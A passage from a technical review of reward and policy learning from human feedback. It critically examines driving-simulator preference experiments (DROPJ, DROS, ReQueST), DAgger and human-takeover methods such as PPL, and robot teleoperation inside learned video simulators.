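| 0.75 | 509 (−235) | 192 (1,014) | 117 (1,332) | 0 (2,097) |
| 0.9 | 567 (−365) | 536 (−173) | 217 (1,095) | 11 (2,034) |
| 1 | 765 (−658) | 788 (−689) | 192 (547) | 63 (2,423) |

Weights of 0.75 and 0.9 satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the car trained with them spent 117 of every 1,000 steps on the grass. That is nearly twice as many as with both weights at 1, where the reasons don't affect the labels. Of the six combinations that satisfy the conditions, three did worse than that. All the good results used a safety weight of 1.

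A likely explanation is that a finite target works poorly for safety. A safety weight of 0.9 sets the target reward gap at $\ln 9$, about 2.2, whether the unsafe car spent one step on the grass or all twenty. A reward that adds up over steps can't easily produce the same gap in both cases. With a weight of 1, any large gap will do. The lesson from the grid is to leave safety preferences at full strength and soften the others.

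### Human driving against ReQueST's search

The comparison with algorithmic query generation uses DROS, a version of the method in which a person drives in the simulator and then, as in ReQueST, labels each moment "good", "unsafe" or "neutral". DROS and ReQueST used the same simulator and the same type of reward model, so they differed mainly in where the trajectories came from. A real person gave the labels for both, whereas Reddy and colleagues had tested ReQueST with labels from a program.

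DROS had a higher mean return than ReQueST at every number of labels tested. For the best model of each method, a one-sided test gave $p = 0.0605$, meaning that a difference at least this large in DROS's favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two models were equally good. A two-sided test would give $p \approx 0.12$. On grass there was no difference ($p = 1$). The later July paper calls the evidence for DROS weak, which is fairer than the conference version's claim that every method significantly improved return over ReQueST.

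Each of these figures comes from ten test games played by one trained model. The tests can show that two particular models differ, but not that the difference would recur with another driver and another set of answers. The main results rely on one person's answers, and Kazantzidis and colleagues report no comparison between drivers. As in the 3D study, they chose each method's best model by its results in the actual environment, which would be risky with a real car.

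To explain the higher return, the team measured how varied the clips were. They slid a window along each clip, scaled the states in it to length 1 and computed the determinant of the matrix of their pairwise products. For two states at an angle $\theta$, this is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & \cos\theta\\ \cos\theta & 1\end{pmatrix} = \sin^2\theta,$$

which is 0 for identical states and 1 for perpendicular ones. Adding up the windows gave an average of 25.64 for DROS clips and 14.38 for ReQueST clips.

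This measures how much happens within a clip. A parked car scores zero, and fifty copies of the same eventful drive would all score well. A two-dimensional map of all the states gives better evidence of wide coverage. On it, the human clips spread out and ReQueST's formed tighter clusters, though a few areas contained only ReQueST clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these are rare situations the car needn't prioritise, but rare situations deserve attention in a safety method. They also sensibly suggest starting with human driving and then running one or a few rounds of ReQueST's search to fill the gaps.

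The biggest gap in this experiment is the lack of a comparison with a simpler baseline, in which the program cuts segments straight from the 600 recorded games. People had already driven those games, including some deliberately unsafe driving. The clips would have been sharper and free of simulator errors, and nobody would have needed to drive again. Without this comparison, it isn't clear what the five minutes in the simulator added. It might have added very little here, though it might add a lot when the recordings come from ordinary traffic, which would contain few mistakes.

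A second missing baseline is random driving inside the simulator. Reddy and colleagues compared their synthesised queries with random ones from the same simulator, and in Car Racing the synthesised queries led to significantly better driving. Human driving would probably beat random driving too, but their comparison didn't test that. Both experiments would take little work now, because *DROPJ*, the code page by ilkaza, links to the recorded games and the trained models. A comparison with MoP-RL, whose planner supplies the clips, would take more work. Kazantzidis and colleagues criticise its overhead but didn't test it.

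### Is the waiting necessary?

The clearest advantage of human driving was time. ReQueST needed 3 minutes and 14 seconds to synthesise one 50-step trajectory. Its return peaked after 45 trajectories, or 2,205 labels, by which point the person had waited 145 minutes and spent another 61 answering. DROS reached its best result with the same number of labels and 5 minutes of driving, for a total of 66 minutes instead of 206. (The 242 minutes of waiting given earlier are for the ReQueST model with 3,675 labels, which the team chose because it also spent less time on grass.)

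Kazantzidis and colleagues argue from this that ReQueST keeps its user in the loop for a long time. But how long the user waits depends on how researchers organise the work. In the 3D study, Rahtz and colleagues used only two rounds of feedback. All 200 optimised clips in the second round came from the same version of the reward model, so computers could produce them between sessions, in any order and on several machines, without keeping the user waiting. At the speed measured for Car Racing, 200 trajectories would take just under 11 hours on one machine, or about half an hour on twenty.

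Large batches have a drawback, because the questions in a batch can't be adapted to the other answers in it. Neither study measured how much this matters. The drawback applies even more to DROPJ, because its trajectories don't depend on any answers.

Human driving also saved only about a fifth of the total computation time. Synthesising 45 trajectories took 2.4 hours, but both methods first needed a simulator that took 10 hours to train. Human driving reduced the total from about 12.4 hours to 10, leaving aside the quick training of the reward model. It would save more on a task in which each search takes much longer.

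Kazantzidis and colleagues add that the one-shot technique doesn't depend on the number of controls, while a gradient search needs more computation as controls are added. This is true of the computer's work, but the person's work does depend on the controls. Arrow keys are enough for steering, accelerating and braking, but the team proposes hand tracking for a robot arm and a full remote-driving rig for large vehicles. Both require buying equipment and finding someone who can use it well.

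### Preferences, ties and reasons

Three more versions of the method help show what the kind of answer a person gives contributes. DROP uses human driving and plain preferences. DROPe also lets the person call two clips equal. DROPJ adds the safety questions.

| What changed | Comparison | Return | Steps on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person drives instead of the search | ReQueST to DROS | Higher, $p = 0.06$ | No difference, $p = 1$ |
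| Preferences and reasons replace labels | DROS to DROPJ | Higher, $p = 0.0002$ | Fewer, $p = 0.015$ |
| The person can answer "equal" | DROP to DROPe | No significant difference, $p = 0.18$ | No significant difference, $p = 0.49$ |
| The person gives reasons | DROPe to DROPJ | Lower, $p = 0.006$ | Fewer, $p = 0.02$ |

Human driving saves waiting time and perhaps modestly improves return. Most of the rest of the improvement in return probably comes from using preferences. After 20 minutes of answering, all three preference methods scored considerably higher than DROS did with the same amount of the person's time. But the published significance tests don't compare DROS with DROP or DROPe, so no $p$-value isolates the effect of preferences.

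The label methods used 50-step clips and planned 25 steps ahead, while the preference methods used 20-step clips and planned 15 ahead. The team tuned the planning distance separately for each method, which is reasonable, but the comparison is therefore between two complete systems rather than between labels and preferences alone.

The reward values also put the label methods at a disadvantage on safety. Their reward model gives 10 for "good", meaning a new patch of road, and −1 for "unsafe", so one new patch offsets ten steps on the grass. These values match the evaluation score, but a car can drive on grass a fair amount and still earn a high reward. DROS might have been much safer with −10 for "unsafe". Until someone tests that, DROPJ's lead over DROS in avoiding grass can't count as evidence that preferences with reasons are a safer kind of feedback than labels.

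The cleanest comparison is between DROPe and DROPJ. The mean return was 2,423 for DROPe and 2,097 for DROPJ, which under the scoring rule means roughly 249 and 210 new patches of road. Reinforcement learning with the true reward reached about 2,800. DROPe spent 63 in 1,000 steps on grass, while DROPJ spent none. The DROPJ car slowed down for bends and stayed on the road, while the others often didn't slow down and ran briefly onto the grass or spun. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest DROPe for a race and DROPJ for a city centre.

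DROPJ made the car safer by reducing the weight the reward model gives to speed and distance, which also explains the lower return. DROPe already gives a label of 1 when a safe clip beats an unsafe one. The reasons in DROPJ keep that label at 1 and reduce the labels for other preferences from 1 to 0.75.

Collecting the reasons took little extra time. An average query took 7.88 seconds with them and 7.36 without, so 500 queries took 66 minutes instead of 62. But DROPJ discards much of what the person says. When the person judges both clips unsafe, the reward model receives only a tie. Those judgements could train a separate detector of unsafe driving without any extra questions.

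The reward model also doesn't receive the content of the reason, only a stronger or weaker label, so it has to infer that the grass was the problem. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) uses the content of the reason to tie the preference to the relevant aspect of the behaviour, so that the model relies less on features that happened to be present. The method, ReCouPLe, achieved up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of its baselines when conditions changed, and twice the performance on new tasks. This is good outside evidence for asking people why they prefer something, though it doesn't test DROPJ's weights.

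### Potholes and other cars

Kazantzidis and colleagues built a harder version of the game, Obstacle Car Racing, with potholes that slow the car down and other cars that follow a simple program. The person now names the most serious thing that went wrong in either clip (hitting a car, hitting a pothole or driving on grass) and then gives a preference. Each reason has its own weight, and only the weight for the most serious one affects the label, so if a car drives on grass and then hits another car, the label uses the weight for car crashes.

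| | Car Racing | With potholes | With potholes and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded games | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| Simulator training | 10 hours | 33 hours | 42 hours |
| Driving in the simulator | 10 games, 5 minutes | 60 games, 30 minutes | 60 games, 30 minutes |
| Queries | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Seconds per query | 7.88 | 8.66 | 9.07 |
| Time spent answering | 66 minutes | 144 minutes | 227 minutes |

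The hardest game took the person more than three times as much work as the easiest, mostly because it needed more queries. Some of the extra queries were needed because simulator errors made more of the clips impossible to judge. If each game in the original environment lasted 30 seconds, as in the simulator, recording 600 games took 5 hours and recording 800 took nearly 7, longer than all the driving and answering that followed.

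With potholes only, softening the default preferences to 0.75 worked again. The car hit fewer potholes and left the road less than with all weights at 1. This time its return was also higher, because the car with all weights at 1 kept getting stuck in potholes. With the pothole weight lowered to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When the grass weight was lowered instead, the car stayed well away from potholes, even if that meant driving on the grass.

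In the hardest test, which added other cars to the road, DROPJ's usual weights showed no clear advantage over plain preferences. The model with a weight of 0.75 on default preferences and the model with all weights at 1, which cancels the effect of the reasons, both had returns slightly below 2,000. The first hit fewer cars but more potholes, and spent more time on grass. The team explains that people had also marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle without reaching it. Those answers count as default preferences, so giving them less weight removed useful warnings.

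Small changes to the weights could still affect which hazards the car avoided. With weights of 0.98 for potholes and cars and 1 for the rest, the car stayed almost entirely off the grass but hit more obstacles. With 0.98 for grass alone, it hit no cars and very few potholes but drove on the grass more. Lowering a weight from 1 to 0.98 replaces an unlimited target gap with one of $\ln 49$, or about 3.9.

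When the team lowered the weight for cars, the car had more collisions, which pushed it into more potholes. Relaxing one safety rule slightly could therefore affect the others in ways that are hard to predict. Finding good weights took repeated test drives in the actual game. Kazantzidis and colleagues hope that common tasks will eventually have standard weights, or that an optimiser can find them.

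The experiments in this game included only versions of DROPJ, so the comparison between human driving and ReQueST comes from a single driving game, in which the road is grey, the grass is green and the camera looks straight down.

### Wrong answers and a second judge

A second person went through all 600 DROPJ queries in Car Racing, using the same human-driven clips. Both people skipped 172 of them because of simulator errors or situations too ambiguous to judge. Of the 428 that at least one person answered, 325 (about three quarters) included an unsafe clip, which is good evidence that the driver produced informative clips. By contrast, very few of the random clips in the 3D study showed an apple being eaten.

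The two people rarely disagreed about safety. Excluding skipped queries, they gave different answers to 6 of the 293 queries with an unsafe clip (2%) and 22 of the 97 in which both clips were safe (23%). A reward model trained on the second person's answers led to a return of 2,086 and no steps on grass, very close to the original result. The car drove near the edge slightly more often, probably because the second person was more willing to call borderline clips safe. This is the study's best evidence that DROPJ's result doesn't depend on one person's answers. It doesn't show whether the result would hold with a different driver, because both people judged the same clips.

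When the team deliberately corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROP and DROPe got much worse, while DROPJ lost some return but stayed almost entirely off the grass. A wrong answer about two safe clips moves DROPJ's label only between 0.25 and 0.75, instead of between 0 and 1. DROPJ still avoided grass fairly well with 10% of the answers about safety wrong, but failed beyond 15%, which is only about 40 wrong answers if the 500 training queries had the same mix as the 600.

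To catch such slips, Kazantzidis and colleagues tried training several reward models on answers known to be correct, then asking the person to check any new answer that differed too much from the models' predictions. In a preliminary test with planted errors, this method easily found the obvious ones. It will also flag honest answers that the models predict poorly, which are the most useful for training. A person under time pressure might change some of these answers just to dismiss the request.

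### How good the simulator has to be

Car Racing may have required far fewer than the 600 recorded games. The team trained another simulator on 25 games and had a person drive and answer queries again. Although this simulator could barely render a bend, DROPJ lost very little return and stayed nearly as safe, while DROPe got clearly worse. With 10 games, both failed. At 30 seconds each, 25 games take less than 13 minutes to play, so for a simple task the recordings needn't take up most of the human effort. The obstacle game usually required more recordings.

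Changing the game after training gave similar results. When the road was narrowed, the DROPe car couldn't stay on it without adjustments to the controller, while the DROPJ car tried to stay on it even where it barely fitted. Both could drive the track in reverse. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made driving much worse. The reward model had probably learned to reward grey and penalise green. A substantive reason, as in Hwang's method, might help prevent this kind of shortcut.

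The recordings also have to include some dangerous situations. Where an accident would be catastrophic, Kazantzidis and colleagues propose treating the area near the cliff edge as the unsafe state. A similar approach worked in the 3D study even without any recorded falls, but DROPJ hasn't been tested this way. With no falls in the recordings, its driver could stop a simulated car just short of the edge and label the clip unsafe, but would learn nothing reliable by driving over it.

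## Human takeovers and demonstrations in hand-built simulators

The driver in DROPJ has to guess what mistakes the agent will make, because it doesn't exist yet. In another approach, a half-trained agent drives while a person watches and takes the controls when it goes wrong. Much of this work uses hand-built simulators, so nobody has to record hundreds of games first.

These methods are forms of imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying a person's actions. Most have no reward model and train the agent's policy directly on what the person did. They still need a way to choose which situations are worth a person's time.

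### Why copying good driving isn't enough

In behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, a person drives and a network learns to predict their action from each state. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings hardly show what to do anywhere else. When the trained policy makes a small mistake and ends up slightly to one side, the view is one that was rare in its training data, and it makes a bigger mistake.

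In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed that a program trained only to copy an expert can fail in situations the expert never encountered. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, a program trained on a person's laps kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help because they were all so similar. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program trained to copy it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

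Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the expert's actions in states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns from the recording.
2. The current policy drives, and the expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches.
3. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on everything.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 several times, the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

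With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. Those 15 laps took about 50 minutes if the program recorded the person's steering five times a second, the same rate at which it controlled the kart.

### How mistakes add up over a long drive

Suppose a drive has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. In the worst case, one mistake ruins every step after it. A first mistake at step 1 then costs $T$, one at step 2 costs $T-1$, and so on. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

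$$\epsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}.$$

Mistakes can also cluster near the start, so the general bound is about twice as large:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert. A lap of Super Tux Kart has about 1,000 steps. At that length, one error in 1,000 steps allows an extra cost of 1,000, which is the whole lap.

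DAgger's bound is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the collected states. If the expert can always get the kart back to the middle within five steps, $u$ is about 5, and one error in 1,000 steps adds about 5 to the cost of a lap.

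This linear growth depends on the expert being able to recover from mistakes. If a wrong turn sends a car over a cliff and it can't return, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. Super Tux Kart avoids this by putting a fallen kart back on the track. The error $\epsilon_N$ may also be well above $\epsilon$, since learners reach more unusual states than experts do. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have, and on the order of $uT$ rounds. That would be thousands of rounds for the kart, although it needed only 15.

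Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the gap between the two bounds comes from how earlier work trained and analysed the clone. If the clone is trained with logarithmic loss on $n$ expert drives, the chance that it departs from the expert at any point in a drive is roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses between. The older analysis guaranteed that figure only for the average step. Since a drive that goes wrong adds at most $T$ to the total cost, the extra cost is about $T\log|\Pi|/n$, which grows linearly with $T$ even though the expert makes no corrections.

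The result assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly, that the policy uses the same rule at every step, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Human drivers are less consistent, and Foster and colleagues show that an inconsistent expert can bring back quadratic growth. The kart's policy was a linear formula applied to images of 25 by 19 pixels, so it was unlikely to match a person exactly. DAgger's success there is good evidence that corrections help a limited model learn from a real person, but it doesn't show that cloning must fail on long drives.

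Corrections can also supply information that demonstrations leave out. In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a real two-armed robot on demonstrations by people wearing instrumented grippers, which recorded motion but not force. On two contact-heavy tasks, two rounds of DAgger raised average progress by 73 percentage points, so it was at most 27% before.

### Taking the controls

The simplest version of DAgger records the person's steering but doesn't let it affect the car. Some evidence supports giving the expert real control. In the Mario experiment, letting the expert play part of the time in the early rounds increased the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 out of about 4,250. Ross and colleagues suggest that this expert freed Mario when he was stuck, which made the data more varied. HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" version from 2019, lets the person decide when to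 take over and trains the agent on the person's actions from those moments.

When a person takes over from the agent, their steering shows what to do, and the interruption shows that the agent's behaviour had become unacceptable. The takeover also marks an informative state, so nobody has to search for one.

People usually take over late because they need time to react. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), another predecessor, therefore treats the states just before a takeover as bad and the states in which nobody intervened as good.

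Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, correct for drivers' late reactions and overreactions. Their system controls a car's speed on a known route. If the driver presses the accelerator from metre 100 to metre 140, the system stretches the recorded speeds backwards by half that distance, so the change begins at metre 80. It then averages the driver's speeds with the planned ones. If the planned speed was 50 km/h and the driver went 60, the new planned speed is about 55. In a simulator study with 43 regular users of driver assistance, these adjustments significantly increased satisfaction and reduced how often drivers intervened.

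The averaging also allows for the possibility that people don't want a car to drive the way they do. Schwager and colleagues cite studies for and against this, including two that found drivers prefer their car to drive more cautiously than they do. A takeover is therefore better evidence that the agent's action was wrong than that the person's action was exactly right.

### Turning one takeover into fifty preferences

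*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses takeovers as comparisons and warns the person earlier. Its method, PPL, runs in MetaDrive, a hand-built driving simulator with heavy traffic. Once a second, the agent proposes a steering angle and an acceleration. A program then calculates where the car would go over the next ten steps, or one second, if it held that action. The path appears on the screen as dots, green if it is safe and red if it leads to a collision. The person can take over with a gamepad or let the agent drive.

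The colours help the person spot danger, but they could also cause false alarms. For example, a car coming out of a bend may be about to straighten up, but the forecast shows it continuing to turn into the verge.

Suppose the agent is heading straight for a parked lorry and the person steers left. PPL saves the current state with the person's action, as DAgger would. It also records that the person prefers "left" to "straight on" in the current state and in each of the first four forecast states. PPL does this at every step while the person is driving, so a one-second takeover produces ten demonstrations and fifty preferences.

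Each of these preferences compares two actions in one state, whereas the earlier methods compared two clips. PPL has no reward model and trains the policy $\pi$ directly, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pref}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid s)\big)\Big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\log\pi(a_h\mid s)\Big],$$

where $a_h$ is the person's action, $a_n$ is the agent's, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The first term is the usual preference loss with $\beta\log\pi$ in place of the predicted reward. At the published setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would have to make the person's action $9^{10}$ (about 3.5 billion) times as likely as its own before the formula gave the preference a probability of 90%. This term therefore pushes the two actions apart almost without limit. The second term is ordinary cloning, which keeps the policy close to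 what the person did. In tests with a simulated expert, the agent completed 4% of drives with the first term alone, 42% with the second alone and 81% with both.

Using more of the forecast isn't always better. A gentle turn to the left might avoid the lorry now, but half a second later the car might need to brake hard, so the copied preference would be wrong. Using too little of the forecast leaves out the dangerous states that the agent is heading for. Cai and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall compared with the person is

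$$O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how wrong the copied preferences are, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits. A longer forecast increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ and reduces $\delta_{\text{dist}}$.

The theorem explains the trade-off but can't be used to choose the length of a stretch. With $\beta = 0.1$, the full bound exceeds the largest possible shortfall once $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ passes about 0.07. The choice of four steps comes from experiments, in which success peaked at four steps and fell with longer stretches.

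Five students with driving licences and video game experience took part in the main test, where each agent trained for 10,000 steps.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Steps driven by a person | Drives completed in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | Person | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) | Person | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | Agent | 3,200 | 45% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Agent | 3,800 | 36% |
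| Intervention Weighted Regression | Person | 5,200 | 23% |
| Human-AI Copilot Optimization | Person | 6,300 | 11% |
| EIL | Person | 6,900 | 1% |
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | 20,000 | 0% |

The students themselves completed 95% of drives. A PPL session took 12 minutes, and the person drove for about three and a half of them, judging by their share of the steps. Practice took extra time, since participants first had to complete ten runs in a row.

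Cai and colleagues also replaced the person with a trained network that took over according to a fixed rule. In the driving task, PPL completed 80% of drives after 1,200 steps of expert control, and PVP completed 56% after 2,500. When a robot arm had to wipe a table, PPL used 200 expert steps and PVP used 2,300, and PPL succeeded more often. When the arm had to place a metal ring over a peg, PPL succeeded 51% of the time after 48,000 expert steps, and PVP succeeded 35% of the time after 49,000.

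Most of the improvement seems to come from telling the agent which action the expert rejected. When the agent only copied the expert's action in the forecast states, it completed 36% of drives, fewer than with ordinary cloning from the same kind of takeovers. None of the experiments removed the forecast from the screen, so they don't show how much the display itself helped.

### Letting the agent ask for help

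A person who decides when to take over has to watch the agent constantly. Alternatively, the agent can request help. Ensemble-DAgger does this when its uncertainty is high, much as ReQueST looks for disagreement between reward models. Thrifty-DAgger requests help when a state is unfamiliar or risky, and keeps the number of requests within a set limit.

In the test with students, these two methods needed less human driving than any of the older methods in which the person chose when to take over. Thrifty-DAgger also did about as well as PVP, the best of those older methods. PPL needed only slightly less human driving than Thrifty-DAgger but completed far more drives.

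PPL improved greatly only when it added the preferences, so its lead doesn't show that people choose better moments for takeovers than agents do. With the simulated expert, PPL without its preferences completed 42% of drives using 2,000 expert steps. Thrifty-DAgger completed 49% using 2,900, and Ensemble-DAgger completed 41% using 3,200. The takeovers chosen by the expert's rule therefore saved some expert time but led to similar driving. It might be possible to add the preferences to an agent's own requests for help too.

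In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) present SPARQ, a system that requests human help if performance drops by more than a set amount or doesn't improve for a set number of steps. It has a fixed budget of requests and has to wait after each one. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube.

| When the arm asked | Share of the budget used | Success |
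|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 61% |
| At every step | 26.6% | 100% |
| At random | 12.6% | 100% |
| By SPARQ's rule | 13.2% | 100% |

SPARQ made half as many requests as asking at every step, but asking at random did just as well with slightly fewer. The task was too easy to show whether the timing of requests matters. The arm receives the cube's position and outputs a position to move to, so it only has to learn to go to the cube. Muraleedharan and Anamika acknowledge that the task is simple. They argue that SPARQ's steady pace would be less tiring than bursts of requests, but they describe no human participants who could confirm this.

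*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on the first seconds after a driver takes over from an automated car, when the driver's mental state is changing quickly and the risk is higher. A hand-built simulator can avoid the problems of a sudden takeover by freezing the scene until the person is ready.

### Replaying a demonstration in new scenes

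A simulator can also generate new demonstrations from a few human ones. MimicGen, an early system for robot arms, cuts human demonstrations into subtasks and splices the pieces together into new trajectories. It keeps the hand's path the same relative to the object. If the hand started 10 cm to the left of a mug in the original demonstration, it starts 10 cm to the left of the mug's new position. MimicGen then runs the new trajectory in the simulator and keeps it if it succeeds. IntervenGen later applied this idea to human corrections.

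These systems still need new scenes, which take a lot of work to build by hand. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates this step by turning a video of a real scene into a simulation and then producing variations with different objects, layouts and tasks. For robots trained in simulation and then used in the real world, varying the objects improved average success by 17%, varying the layout by 21% and varying the tasks by 40%.

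Replaying demonstrations can't add a strategy that the person never demonstrated. If the person always picked up the mug by its handle, a thousand copies won't show what to do when the handle is broken. Replaying also can't correct errors in the simulator's physics. SimFoundry uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction, so if it underestimates a mug's mass, every copy will have the same error.

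Keeping only the successes can also make the data less varied. Suppose a replay works 90% of the time with the mug in the middle of the table but 20% of the time near the edge. After 100 attempts at each, only 20 of the 110 successful replays show the mug near the edge, where the robot needs the most practice.

For reward learning, the more serious problem is that the copies contain no new human judgements. A program checks whether the mug reached the shelf, but not whether a person would be happy with how it got there. The failures the program discards might be more useful to show to a person.

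In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) use a similar technique for humanoid robots. They record one demonstration by teleoperation (a person controlling the robot remotely) and replay it from slightly different starting positions. They also collected 51.5 hours of teleoperation in simulation. Even so, the robots succeeded much less often in new tasks or scenes, and the benefit of extra demonstrations varied between policies and tasks.

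### How much attention supervision takes

Counting takeovers can understate how much human time supervision takes. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control for navigating cities, examined the effect of longer takeovers in 29 scenarios. The number of takeovers fell, because one long takeover covered several moments that would each have needed a short one, but the person spent more time in control. For example, twenty takeovers of 0.2 seconds take 4 seconds, while five takeovers of 3 seconds take 15.

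Time in control doesn't include the time spent watching. In a 12-minute session, the students would have driven for about three and a half minutes with PPL and six with PVP, but watched for all 12 with either method. PPL can also reduce the time spent watching because it learns faster. It did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000.

Cai and colleagues say the forecast greatly reduces mental effort because the person no longer has to predict where the car will go. This is plausible, but they didn't measure workload, and checking a new forecast every second could also be tiring.

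A lapse in the person's attention affects EIL and PPL differently. EIL treats the absence of a takeover as approval, so if the person looks away while the car drifts, the agent learns that drifting is fine. PPL learns only from takeovers, so a missed one means less training data but doesn't add a false label.

Long tasks require much more watching. The agent in the ring task trained for 200,000 steps. At the pace of the driving sessions, a person would have to watch for four hours and be in control for just under one hour. A program supervised the agent in that experiment, so it provides no evidence about how well a person would do in the third or fourth hour, though a person could pause a hand-built simulator at any point and continue later.

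## Teleoperating robots inside learned video simulators

In DROPJ, a person drives a car through a learned simulator to produce clips for someone to judge. In 2026, several robotics teams built similar systems in which a person controls a robot arm to produce demonstrations, which nobody judges. The operator watches generated video of the robot and, for example, moves its gripper to a mug, lifts the mug and puts it on a plate. The system records each image with the operator's action, and a policy for the real robot learns to copy the actions. Because this is imitation learning, it needs no queries and no reward model.

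A learned video simulator lets people teleoperate a robot without needing the physical robot or the objects it handles. Teleoperating a real robot makes it unavailable for other work, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt. A programmed simulator also avoids these problems, but someone has to model the objects and estimate how heavy and slippery they are. A learned video simulator learns appearance and physics from recordings, at least some of which must come from a real robot.

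### Interactive World Simulator

Wang, Syed and colleagues (March 2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained simulators for six tasks on a real two-armed robot, including grasping a mug, threading a rope through clips and sweeping a pile of small pieces into a tray. For each task, one person spent about six hours recording about 600 episodes of play, meaning free interaction with the objects rather than attempts at the task. Each episode lasts 20 seconds (200 steps at ten steps a second). Two of the later systems build on this one or are compared with it.

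Like the simulator for Car Racing, this one consists of an encoder, a predictor and a decoder. The predictor and the decoder are both consistency models, which learn to turn noise into a clean result in very few steps. Most video generators need many steps per frame, which makes them too slow for a person to control in real time. Errors also build up as the predictor works from its own output, so Wang and colleagues added a little noise to the past frames during training to teach the predictor to handle imperfect ones.

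Training took about 18 hours on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor. The simulator runs at 15 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card. To keep it fast and stable, the team used images of 128 by 128 pixels and restricted the robot's movement. For example, the gripper moves only in a plane when pushing a T-shaped block.

Wang and colleagues report that the simulator stays stable for more than ten minutes. They support this with example videos, but their numerical comparison with real recordings covers only 19.2 seconds. Over that period, the simulator's mean squared pixel error was 0.005, compared with 0.012 for the next best simulator, designed by Hafner and colleagues. The comparison used an unofficial version of Hafner's simulator, trained from scratch on the new recordings.

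To record a demonstration, the operator starts from an image of the scene and uses either a keyboard or a kinematic device, a lightweight mechanical arm moved by hand. For example, to grasp a mug with the device, the operator makes the grasping motion over an empty table while the mug appears on the screen.

### A hundred demonstrations from each source

The main experiment trained policies on 100 demonstrations and varied how many came from the simulator. Demonstrations from both sources used the same starting arrangements and recording procedure. The table gives average task scores for the lowest and highest simulator shares, for three of the four kinds of policy. Diffusion Policy and ACT are standard imitation methods, and $\pi_{0.5}$ is a large model already trained on other robot data.

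| Policy | All simulated | All real |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that simulated demonstrations are about as good as real ones. The first two rows support this, and mixtures of the two sources scored about the same. But $\pi_{0.5}$ tended to improve as the share of real data grew, and the gap of nearly 16 points between all-simulated and all-real data is too large to call the sources equivalent for that policy.

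Each real-world score for a given task, policy and data mixture comes from only ten attempts. On a pass-or-fail task, seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%. Averaging over tasks reduces this uncertainty, but it can't rule out a moderate loss from using simulated data.

A more precise test took place entirely in software. The team trained a learned simulator to imitate MuJoCo, a programmed physics simulator, and compared policies trained on demonstrations from each. With 5 to 100 demonstrations, the two sources gave similar results over 100 attempts per policy. However, this learned simulator was trained on 10,000 episodes of random movement, about 17 times as many as were used for the real tasks, because a program could generate them.

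### Feeling the contact

In Interactive World Simulator, operators can't feel contact, such as a simulated eraser pressing against a whiteboard. *HapticWorld* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends the simulator to predict the torque at each of the robot's joints. The program subtracts the torque due to gravity, and motors in the operator's control arm reproduce the rest, so the operator feels resistance when the simulated robot touches something.

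The simulator predicts torque from the position the operator commands, not the position the robot reaches. When a real robot presses on a whiteboard, it stops at the surface, but the commanded position is behind the surface. As the operator pushes harder, the image hardly changes, but the gap between the two positions grows, and so does the force. On recordings held back from training, each joint's average torque error was between 3.5% and 4.8% of its peak torque.

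The team collected 50 demonstrations per condition for each of three tasks, trained one policy on each set, and tested each policy 20 times on the real robot.

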